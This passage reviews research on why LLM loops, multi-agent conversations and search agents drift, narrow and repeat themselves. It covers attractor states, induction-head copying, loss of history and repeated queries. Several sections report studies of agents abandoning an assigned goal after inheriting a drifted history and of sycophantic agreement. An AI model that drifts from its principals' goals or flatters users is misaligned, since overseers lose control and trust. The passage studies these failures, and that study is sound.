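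The vocabulary kept growing in these 15 runs, but the meaning soon stopped drifting further from the start. The last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten. Over the second half of the runs, the distance from the start rose by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A simple curve describes this levelling-off:

D(t) = d × (1 − e^(−γ(t−1)))

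Here D(t) is the distance between round t and round 1, d is the level it approaches, and γ sets how quickly it gets there. If γ is 0.1, for example, the distance reaches 63% of its final level by round 11 and 99% by round 47. Kong and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 50 rounds of each run and used it to predict the average distance over the last 50. The predictions were off by 0.060 on average, so the early part of a run gives a rough idea of where it will level off. They were least accurate for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose three runs all ended further from the start than predicted, by an average of 0.102.

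Without a task, Phi-4 seems to have written largely about how to handle tasks in general. Kong and colleagues sorted its text by meaning and found two groups, both of which appeared in all three runs. Words such as "clarity", "context" and "guidance" were typical of one group, and "feedback", "engagement" and "strategies" of the other. These words would suit almost any project, as one would expect from a conversation with no details to work from.

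In a separate analysis, all four models also moved from making statements towards asking questions as their runs went on. A loop may therefore start to produce questions even without instructions to do so.

### Narrowing or staying on topic?

Kong and colleagues call the distance from the first ten rounds "within-run semantic diversity" and treat a low value as a sign of collapse. In a chain with a seed question, though, the designer usually wants later rounds to stay close to the start. The runs Kong and colleagues studied had no topic to stay on, so a low distance doesn't show success at a task. It doesn't necessarily show collapse either, because a conversation that covers the same broad range of subjects throughout could also produce a low distance.

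This distance can be misleading. Suppose the first ten rounds of a conversation give equal space to five unrelated subjects, whose embeddings are at right angles to one another. One run goes on covering all five equally, so its distance from the start stays at 0. Another run narrows to one subject. The average of the five directions has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them, so the second run ends at a distance of 0.55 and gets the higher diversity score even though it covers fewer subjects.

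One has to measure how varied each stretch of the conversation is, without comparing it to the start, to tell whether the conversation is narrowing or holding steady. Kong and colleagues also took several such measurements.

| Measure | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score of ten short passages (maximum 10) | 7.16 | 6.96 |
| Effective number of topics per ten rounds | 2.38 | 1.65 |
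| Share of the main topic | 71% | 84% |
| Change of topics between neighbouring blocks | 0.165 | 0.103 |

All four measures would stay level in a steady conversation, but they all moved toward narrowing. For the Vendi Score, the program repeatedly drew ten passages of 16 tokens from the first third of a run and ten from the last third. The score, which the paper divides by ten, fell from 0.716 to 0.696. This is a fall of only about 3%, and its 95% confidence interval comes close to including no change. The fall may be small partly because passages of about a dozen words differ a lot from one another even within a conversation on a single subject.

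The drop in topics is much larger, at 31%. It comes from a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a text belongs to each group. This one used 20 groups and compared the first 100 rounds with the last 100. The effective number of topics is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. This is the formula for the Vendi Score with topic shares in place of eigenvalues. Ten rounds split 84% to 16% between two topics would score 1.55. Because the method counts words and doesn't use embeddings, it provides a fairly independent check. Kong and colleagues repeated it with six different numbers of topics and ten random starting points for each, and all 60 versions showed narrowing.

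They also used the file-compression program gzip to measure how much new text each block of ten rounds added. They compressed the earlier conversation by itself and then again with the new block attached. The increase in compressed size shows how much of the block gzip could not copy from earlier text. Later blocks added less for their length. The longer history explains little of this decline after the first few blocks, because gzip searches only about the last 32,000 characters for text to copy.

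The text also became more closely tied to the run that produced it. Late rounds compressed better when preceded by their own history than when preceded by the history of another run by the same model, or by their own history in shuffled or reversed order. This advantage grew over time.

These measurements are good evidence that the conversations narrowed. The distance of 0.192 adds little to that evidence, but it does show that the models didn't keep drifting further from where they started.

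### How people compare

Kong and colleagues also compared the models with people on Reddit. They gave six questions from the forum r/AskReddit to groups of three copies of a model, using four different models. These groups therefore had a topic. They then compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of human comments on the same question.

Human discussions were on average 0.507 away from their opening 200 tokens, compared with 0.367 for the models' discussions. Both figures are higher than 0.192, probably because short passages vary more than ten rounds of conversation taken together. By the Vendi Score, 20 passages from the same part of a discussion were equivalent to 11.2 different ones for people and 5.0 for models. Over a discussion, the human score rose by 0.5 and the models' score fell by 0.3.

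A Reddit thread isn't a close match for a loop, though. Many commenters answer the original question without replying to one another, so a thread is partly a collection of separate first answers. Each thread also had more participants than the model groups, which had three copies each. Adjusting for the number of participants reduced the difference in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the difference in Vendi Score from 6.3 to 4.5.

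In a larger comparison of 2,000 Reddit threads with the models' topic-free conversations, the gap appeared by the second message. At that point, the Reddit threads were at a distance of 0.690 from the first message and the models' conversations were at 0.283. By message 92, the figures were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk from 0.407 to 0.290. Most of the gap was there before the models had a long history that could narrow what they wrote, so it reflects how varied a crowd's comments are more than what a long loop does to a model. The opposite trends in the Vendi Score are better evidence of narrowing, though they are small and come from only six questions.

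### One model on its own

A self-prompting chain usually has one model, not three. Kong and colleagues tested this case by running a single copy of a model for 200 rounds, three times for each of four models. The copy kept its stored history, and after the initial prompt it read only its own text. This is the closest of their experiments to a plain question chain, although the model had no instruction to ask questions.

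The distance from the start again rose early and then levelled off. None of the four models differed significantly on this measure from its own three-copy version, so a model doesn't need a partner for its text to settle. (None of the thirteen changes that Kong and colleagues tried in the group version reliably restored a wide range of meaning, either.)

The single copies also scored low on vocabulary, which kept growing in the group runs. A lone copy writes less text per round than three copies that react to one another, and this alone would reduce the number of different words. Still, the new words that keep appearing in a group conversation can make the text seem more varied than it is to someone judging by eye.

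With GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, separate runs by a single copy were significantly more alike than separate runs by a group of three. GPT-4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. Restarting an open-ended chain may therefore be a poor way to get new material from some models.

### Short outputs that turn into loops

The outputs in those experiments narrowed in meaning but kept introducing new words. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* reports much cruder repetition in a setup that removed the instructions and the history as well as the task. Two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, took turns continuing each other's latest output. Each run began with one sentence and lasted 25 turns, or 50 outputs. The 50 starting sentences came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, with ten from each.

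The researchers read the results and found that 35 of the 50 runs had become repetitive. The repetition began early in some runs and in the last few turns of others, and it happened with starting sentences from every source. Once it began, it usually continued to the end. Low cosine distance between consecutive outputs was the clearest sign of repetition, and a rule that flagged a run after three low distances in a row could detect it automatically.

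One of these runs drifted off topic before it began to repeat itself. It started with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to the coffee shops of New Orleans and New York, and then produced the sentence "I like to go to the local grocery store." The next sentences differed only in their last words, which named a pharmacy, a post office, a library and a bank.

Some of the 15 runs that avoided repetition drifted far from their starting sentence, and a few changed suddenly to computer code, lists or numbers.

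The set-up probably explains much of the 70% rate. Each output could contain at most 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, so many stopped mid-sentence. The other model then saw only that fragment. If the fragment is part of a list of similar sentences, the easiest continuation is another item. The researchers note that longer outputs might change the pattern. Base models are also more likely than chat models to continue a list. The result suggests that chains passing on short texts without any history risk getting stuck, but it doesn't indicate how often a current chat model would.

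### Agents told to do what they want

Szeider gave each agent a memory in which it could store, search and delete notes, and a way to message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that started the next one. The standing instruction was "You have no external task and can do what you want". Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run.

Of the 18 agents, seven carried out projects, four ran experiments on themselves and seven developed philosophies of their own nature.

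| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy of its own nature | Average messages to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One of the o3 agents started by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. It then proposed an ant-inspired search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea and looked for bugs in it, though it could not run the program. Each cycle built on the one before and became more specific. This is the opposite of the decline in the relay experiments, and the difference may come from the agent's memory and from having something definite to improve.

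A Gemini agent tried to predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it read its stored notes first. It then changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action.

One of the Opus agents moved through several well-known ideas: the Ship of Theseus (whether an object remains the same after all its parts have been replaced), Conway's Game of Life, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, theories of consciousness and chaos theory. This would count as topic drift in a chain with a seed question. But the agent used every idea to explore the same question of what it was, so the run was also narrow.

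Szeider concludes that some models consistently choose one type of activity. This is likely but far from certain, because each model had only three runs. A model that chose projects in 70% of its runs would still choose them in all three about a third of the time. All six models also ran at low temperatures (0 to 0.2), which would make their runs more alike.

The set-up probably also encouraged the interest in self-examination. The instruction describes the agent as existing in cycles, having persistent memories and being "designed for continuous exploration", and it gives the agent no other subject.

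The operator also influenced some of the runs, so these loops weren't fully closed. When the Opus agent linked Gödel's theorems to its own situation, the operator questioned the link, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. The operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent has the freedom to explore. GPT-5 and o3, which did only projects, wrote to the operator less than most of the other agents did. Asking for less guidance may have helped them stay on their projects, or having a project may have left them with less to ask.

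To guard against repetition, Szeider's program compared the embeddings of the agent's reflections from different cycles. It gave a moderate warning when the similarity passed 70% and a stronger one above 80%, though the agent could ignore either. The program rarely gave a warning. This suggests that the agents didn't keep writing near-identical reflections, but ten cycles give little time for repetition to develop, and the thresholds are hard to interpret without calibration. An agent could also spend every cycle on one theme without triggering a warning if it approached the theme from different directions.

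### Where different models end up

The Opus agents' interest in their own nature resembles a pattern that Anthropic described in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the two models. When copies of Claude talked to each other at length, they tended to reach what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The technology magazine Stuff quotes the card's list of recurring subjects as "consciousness exploration, existential questioning, and spiritual/mystical themes".

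According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of the conversations between copies of Claude followed the same course. The copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols with very few different words. In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish discuss the behaviour with an interviewer, who reads out a sample that begins "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

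By the last stage, the conversation contains little except near-duplicates and has lost almost all specific content. Its vocabulary also shrinks, whereas the vocabulary in Kong and colleagues' group runs kept growing. One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns the other's positive tone slightly more strongly. A tendency that grew by 5% every turn would be more than four times as strong after 30 turns.

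Ko and Geiping looked for similar end points in other models. Two copies of a model debated 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each, with one copy supporting a position and the other opposing it. Because these debates had topics, they show less about a model's choice of subject than the task-free runs do. The researchers also subtracted the average embedding for each topic before comparing the final responses, which removes much of the subject matter and leaves mainly how each model discusses it. An end region in this study is therefore closer to a shared style than to a shared subject.

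They conclude that each model has an end region of its own, and support this with a separation score:

score(A) = (average squared distance between A's endings and those of the nearest other model, B) / (spread of A's endings)

The spread is the average squared distance of A's endings from their centre. The scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. If W stands for spread and c for the distance between centres, then

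score(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + c²/W(A)

Only the last term depends on how far apart the two models' centres are. In the highest score, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 1 comes from the formula, 1.99 from the wide spread of the nearest model's endings and 1.09 from the distance between centres. The table gives the distance term for every model, calculated from Ko and Geiping's figures. It also shows how the spread across topics changed from the first turn to the last.

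| Model | Separation score | Part due to distance between centres | Final spread ÷ initial spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (ten turns only) | 1.84 | 0.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
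| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

A low value in the third column doesn't prove that two models' endings overlap, because groups can be wide in most of an embedding's 384 dimensions and still be separate in a few. The last column is stronger evidence against an attractor. If a model drew different debates towards one region, its responses on different topics should become more alike. This happened for three models, but the other five models' responses spread out.

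Other evidence for model-specific habits is stronger. Ko and Geiping got similar end regions when they repeated some of the debates and when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. Kong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise their five models from 200-round conversations, then tested it on separate 1,000-round conversations. It identified the right model 97.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 93% in the first 200 rounds to 99% in the last 200, so the models didn't converge on a common way of writing.

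These habits can also spread between models. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the models' final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners. It also commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners began to do the same. So when one model asks questions and another answers them, changing the answering model could also change the questions.

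## Why models lose the seed question and return to their own text

Researchers have proposed several causes for drift and repetition. They tested some by changing an agent's context or a model's behavior and measuring the effect, but for others they have only found correlations. All of this evidence comes from tool-using agents, conversations between models and long answers to hard problems, so applying it to question chains is an inference.

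### Copying from the context

A language model uses its context through attention heads, components that let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns that have already occurred. Suppose the context contains the sentence "Some cooks add grape leaves to keep pickles crisp", and the model has since written "Why do grape". Another head has already given each token a trace of the one before it, so "leaves" carries a trace of "grape". At the second "grape", the induction head matches that trace and makes "leaves" more likely as the next token. If B followed A earlier, B becomes more likely when A appears again, whatever the two tokens mean.

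Copying from earlier text helps a model keep names and terms consistent. In a long chain, however, nearly all the text it can copy is its own. After 100 rounds of 500 tokens each, a 30-token seed question makes up 0.06% of the transcript.

Kong and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find its induction heads, they gave the model a random series of tokens twice in a row. The model can predict the second series only by copying the first, so they picked the heads that attended most to the correct earlier tokens. They then replayed transcripts of conversations between models and found 759 places where a token had appeared before and one continuation had usually followed it. The model's logit (raw score) for that continuation was on average 3.92 higher than for other tokens that had followed the same token, which makes it about 50 times as likely. The usual continuation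 ranked first among all tokens in 61.1% of cases and in the top ten in 84.1%.

The four strongest induction heads put 0.214 of their attention on places where the usual continuation had occurred, and 0.129 on comparable places where a different one had. In rounds where this gap was larger, the usual continuation's score also tended to be further ahead (a correlation of 0.62).

These results are only correlations, because Kong and colleagues don't report switching the heads off to see whether conversations stayed more varied. A continuation may also be common in a transcript because it is common in English, as "the" is after "of", and the model would then rank it highly without copying. Comparing the continuation's score with and without the earlier text would distinguish the two explanations.

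Kong and colleagues tried to suppress copying directly. In new conversations between copies of the same model, their program penalised any token that would bring a message close to recent ones. Vocabulary grew, but the average distance from the first ten rounds was 0.110, compared with 0.144 in ordinary runs. Separate runs also became more alike, with an average distance of 0.108 instead of 0.214. This suggests that copying from recent messages isn't the whole explanation. However, the comparison is flawed because the altered program always took the highest-scoring token, while ordinary runs sampled at a temperature of 0.9. That difference alone could make separate runs more alike.

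### How repetition starts and sustains itself

Repetition can make further repetition more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* describes how a model grows more confident in continuing a passage as it repeats it. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of repeating a sentence and each repeat doubles the odds of another, the chance after five repeats is 78%. The idea is older than reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Xu and colleagues analysed repetition in earlier text generators in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022).

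Reasoning models can repeat a meaning before they repeat the wording. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For one loop, they grouped the model's sentences by the model's internal activity as it wrote them. The model cycled among the same groups while its wording still varied, and only later began to repeat itself word for word. At that point, its uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. If question chains behave the same way, reworded questions would appear before exact repeats, and a check for matching words would detect the loop too late.

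Loops often seem to start when a model can't find a way forward. Duan and colleagues noticed that many began after a series of failed attempts, with sentences opening with "But" or "Wait". Difficulty also mattered in *Wait, Wait, Wait...*, which tested models on competition mathematics. The paper counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always took the most likely token, it looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Across all problems, it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from.

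The paper offers a simple explanation for this gap. Suppose that in the training examples, the writer goes back over earlier work with probability p and otherwise takes the one step that makes progress. A small model may be unable to tell that step from n − 1 others, so it divides the remaining probability equally among all n:

probability of each forward step = (1 − p) / n

If p is 0.3 and n is 5, each forward step has a probability of 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is the most likely single choice, even though the training examples moved forward 70% of the time. At low temperature, the model will keep going back. The researchers reproduced this by training small models from scratch to find paths through a branching graph. The models looped often at low temperature and much less at higher ones. This is stronger evidence than the observations of large models because the researchers controlled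 the difficulty of the task. However, the task is far simpler than writing a question.

The same arithmetic might apply to question chains for a different reason. An answer may suggest ten good follow-ups, none clearly better than the others, while there is only one obvious way to restate the previous question. If the follow-ups split 70% of the probability equally, each has 7%, and a model at temperature 0 picks the restatement, which has 30%. This would fit the earlier finding that Qwen models copied old questions at temperature 0 but wrote more genuine follow-ups at 1.0.

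### When earlier behaviour outweighs the instruction

The seed question could also lose influence just because more text separates it from the current step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that ran a simulated investment fund. Each agent had to maximise profits for a set period, then return to its main goal of minimising the emissions of the companies it owned. GPT-4o mini had trouble returning after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

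To test distance by itself, they replaced the profit period with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original experiment on nearly every measure, so distance explains little of the drift. In another version, they kept the user's messages from the profit period and replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text. Drift then increased with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour.

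Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with drift in the original experiment were not statistically significant. The scoring is also a problem, because an agent that imitates nonsense can't buy or sell shares and so gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They calculated drift at each step as

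drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

The agent's goal this time was profit, but messages from staff and investors pressed it to cut emissions. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, all the newer models scored about zero, meaning almost no drift. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, even though their instructions still stated the original goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder test, where the goal had changed partway through the history, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

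This is direct evidence that the drifted history matters, because the same models behaved well without it. But part of the drift came from failing to undo earlier actions. In the harder test, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. A question chain has no such holdings to sell, so these scores may overstate how much its history would make it drift.

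Another test used each model's own text. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal at the top of its context to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Messages arguing for profit probably contributed to the failures. Even so, the result suggests restating the seed question in every prompt may not be enough for some models if the history is full of drifted questions.

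How well a model follows instructions in general doesn't reliably predict whether it will drift after taking over an inherited history. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models that drifted. Results from a simulated emergency room also suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the task.

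### Losing the record of what has been done

When a program replaces an agent's older history with a summary, the record of what the agent has already done can disappear. *DeLoop* measured the effect on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through many tool calls. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent repeated at least one earlier call and got the same result.

| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
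|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini figures include short runs that never needed a summary. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro did need one, summarizing raised the rate from 33.1% to 61.9%, with one run per task in each condition. This subset may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers selected tasks on which the summarized run had become long, and repeating calls makes a run longer. The increase from 21.3% to 34.3% over all 300 tasks avoids that problem.

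In a more controlled experiment, Qwen3-8B chose its next action at 300 points taken from its runs, with and without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since nothing else differed, the missing record caused the extra repeats.

The record can be short. At 150 other points, all of which had led to a repeat in the original run, the researchers varied what the context said about the earlier call:

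| What the context contained | Share of samples that repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The call and its result in full | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| Nothing about the call | 43.3% |

In another probe, a note that the agent had proposed a call but not made it left the repeat rate at about 74%, the same as with no note. Adding the result to the note lowered the rate to 29.0%. This suggests that a list of past questions in a question chain might work better if it included a short version of each answer.

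Keeping the record still doesn't prevent repetition over a whole run. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history. This isn't surprising, because those runs averaged about 12 steps, and a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would produce at least one in about a third of them. Summaries with an explicit list of past actions didn't help either, as 62.7% of those runs contained a repeat. Agents evidently overlook records they have, which is why *DeLoop* uses training.

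These findings concern exact repeats. For Qwen3-8B, summarizing raised exact repeats from 6.6% to 24.8% of all calls, but near-duplicate calls fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. The study counted a call as a near-duplicate if it used the same tool with different inputs and either got the same result or changed the inputs only slightly. Losing history could therefore have a different effect in a question chain, where the model usually changes the wording.

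### Keeping the history or dropping it

These results make it hard to choose how much history to keep in a chain, because a long history gives the model more of its own text to copy and more past behaviour to imitate, while a short one removes the evidence that the model has already asked a question. Both problems appeared in the paraphrasing experiments described earlier, where a loop with no history alternated between two wordings and a loop with one extra step of history cycled through three.

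Removing some of the history doesn't necessarily restore variety. Kong and colleagues switched off long-term memory in conversations between copies of GPT-4-mini but kept the most recent messages. Vocabulary increased, but separate runs became significantly more alike in meaning and moved no further from where they started. The models could still copy from the recent messages, so the test doesn't show what would happen with no history.

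A possible compromise is to keep each question but drop most of the surrounding text. The one-line notes in *DeLoop* support this, since they prevented nearly as many immediate repeats as the full record did. But the poor results from summaries with action lists show that an approach can work for one step and still fail over a run. A model may also continue the pattern in a list of similar questions.

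### Training to agree and to refuse

Models may also converge because training has made them agreeable. If each message accepts and extends the one before, the conversation is unlikely to change direction. This tendency to accommodate the other party's views is called sycophancy. Kong and colleagues tested it by changing the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Researchers used 2,000 survey questions, each with one answer that matched the user's views and one that didn't. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of answer to find a direction associated with agreement, then shifted its activity in the opposite direction as it wrote. On 300 other questions, the difference in log-probability between the matching answer and the other fell from 1.529 to 0.632, so the matching answer went from about 4.6 times as likely to about 1.9 times. Some agreement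 remained, but a stronger shift damaged the model's writing. Even at the chosen setting, the model began its response to a question about whether 2 + 2 = 4 with "No" before calling the sum a fact.

Conversations between the adjusted copies did not become significantly more varied. Their distance from the start rose by an average of 0.022, well within the margin of error. But with only three runs in each condition, the true increase could be as high as about 0.085, which would be large compared with the average distance of 0.144 in this model's ordinary runs. The test makes sycophancy unlikely to be the only cause, but it may still contribute substantially. The test also relied on distance from the start and distance between runs, and these measures alone can't show whether conversations narrowed.

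The evidence on safety training is weaker. Kong and colleagues tested two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse fewer requests, Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B, and neither showed a significant increase in variety. But they compared these models with different ones, not with the same models before retraining, so any effect of relaxed safety training can't be separated from other differences between the models.

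Other evidence suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, does reduce variety. Kong and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kirk and colleagues that found this in the output of single models. The findings can all be true if post-training narrows a model's range from the start but doesn't cause the further narrowing during a run. Neither of these two tests included a plain base model, so they can't show what happens without post-training. Base models do get stuck in the short-output runs described earlier, so repetition doesn't require post-training.

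Some kinds of post-training may still make it worse. On Duan and colleagues' loop-prone tasks, the base version of Qwen3-14B repeated whole statements in 0.2% of answers, compared with 5.4% for the finished reasoning model. Of two models built on Qwen2.5-14B, the ordinary assistant version never repeated statements in this way, while the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 37.1% of answers. Loops of digits were about equally common in all four models. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which gives a loop more time to form, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

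## Repetition in search agents and automated research loops

Search agents and automated research loops repeat themselves even though each step returns something the model didn't write, such as web pages or a measured score. Search agents sometimes send almost the same query again, while research loops keep making new edits that carry out the same few ideas.

### Repeated queries in real use

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and used a judge model to sort about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries into four types of move.

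| Move | Share of pairs | Average cosine similarity | Overlap of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to another side of the topic | 37.1% | 0.55 | 7% |
| Repeat the query, exactly or nearly | 32.2% | 0.97 | 78% |
| Narrow the query | 21.8% | 0.78 | 23% |
| Broaden the query | 9.0% | 0.80 | 23% |

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity of the two lists of results. Two ten-page lists with nine pages in common have a similarity of 82%, so a repeated query usually returned almost the same pages. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so repeating a query later would not return anything newer.

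Repetition was most common in fact-finding sessions, which made up 89% of the sample. It accounted for 33.7% of moves in these sessions overall and 42.68% by step nine, compared with 18.2% overall in sessions that needed reasoning. Ning and colleagues warn that the repeats could come from a stalled search, careful checking or limits in the agents' software. The logs don't include the agents' instructions or memory, or whether any answer was right.

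The rise by step nine could also occur because the figure includes only sessions that lasted that long. If agents stop once they find an answer, the later steps come mostly from difficult searches, and the rate could rise even if no agent became more repetitive as it went on.

Some repeats may also come from separate agents. All the sessions came from 558 internet addresses, so many agents probably shared an address. The researchers grouped queries from the same address into one session when they were close in meaning and time. If somebody ran two copies of an agent on the same question at once, their matching queries could look like one agent repeating itself.

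The sessions showed little topic drift. The average cosine distance between the first and last query was 0.21 in fact-seeking sessions and 0.28 in reasoning sessions, compared with about 0.88 for random pairs of queries. But the method limits the drift within a session, because it starts a new session when a query moves too far in meaning.

Search results seem to influence the next query. On average, 54% of the words that agents added to a query had appeared in pages returned earlier in the session. It is unclear how much of this overlap is coincidence, since long pages contain many common words and there is no comparison with unrelated pages.

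### New wording, old results

An agent can change its query and still get mostly documents it has already seen. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 runs of the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. All ten were new at the first search, but on average 7.6 were new at the second, 6.6 at the third and 3.9 from the eighth on. Consecutive queries were related but far from identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs.

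In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same search tool, 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers could also check whether the new documents were useful. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches added no new relevant document. Most of these searches found nothing relevant, and the rest found relevant documents that the agent had already seen.

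Few of these wasted searches closely repeated the query just before them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted a query as a repeat if its Jaccard similarity to the previous one was at least 0.85. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, repeated 5.0% of its consecutive queries and answered 38.0% of the questions correctly. The other five agents repeated at most 1.5%. The most accurate of them, GLM 5.1, repeated almost none and answered 74.1% correctly.

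Across the six agents, the rank correlation between repetition and accuracy was −0.83. With only six agents, random rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. More repetitive agents were slightly less likely to find a document containing the answer, but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for general differences between agents. Repeated queries may therefore be more a sign of a weak agent than a cause of its wrong answers.

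Changing direction often did not predict failure. Kimi K2.6 switched to a very different query in 70% of its moves, more than any other agent, and still answered 69.2% of the questions correctly. Two questions show how this habit can help or hurt:

- **A state bird.** The question described a US state through a series of clues. Kimi tried one state after another until it reached Idaho and its mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away every clue that didn't fit.
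- **The author of an article.** GLM 5.1 worked out the author step by step in 37 searches. Kimi ran 90 searches, 54 of them in new directions, and never found the author.

A repetition detector would miss GLM's mistake on the first question, because an agent can be stuck on one idea even when all its queries are different.

Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call the long, fruitless endings "rational continuation under failed retrieval". The agent keeps searching because it still lacks the answer, so failure may cause long or repetitive runs rather than result from them.

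### Rephrasing and aimless broadening

Agents repeat themselves even when they look up simple facts. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models find the release years of books and products, the ages of Nobel laureates and the growth rates of economies. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A judge model classified 9% of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item as the same search. For example, gpt-oss-120b followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey".

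The other 91% changed the search, but often without addressing what had gone wrong. After searching for the release year of "Desertion", Claude tried "'Desertion' book film movie 2024 2023 2022 2021". This query has more words and numbers than the first but doesn't narrow the search.

In some runs, the model passed each item to a second copy of itself, which did the searching and returned only its final answer. The rate of repeated searches was 11% in these runs and 7% when the model searched directly. Nearly all of the increase came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8% to 19%.

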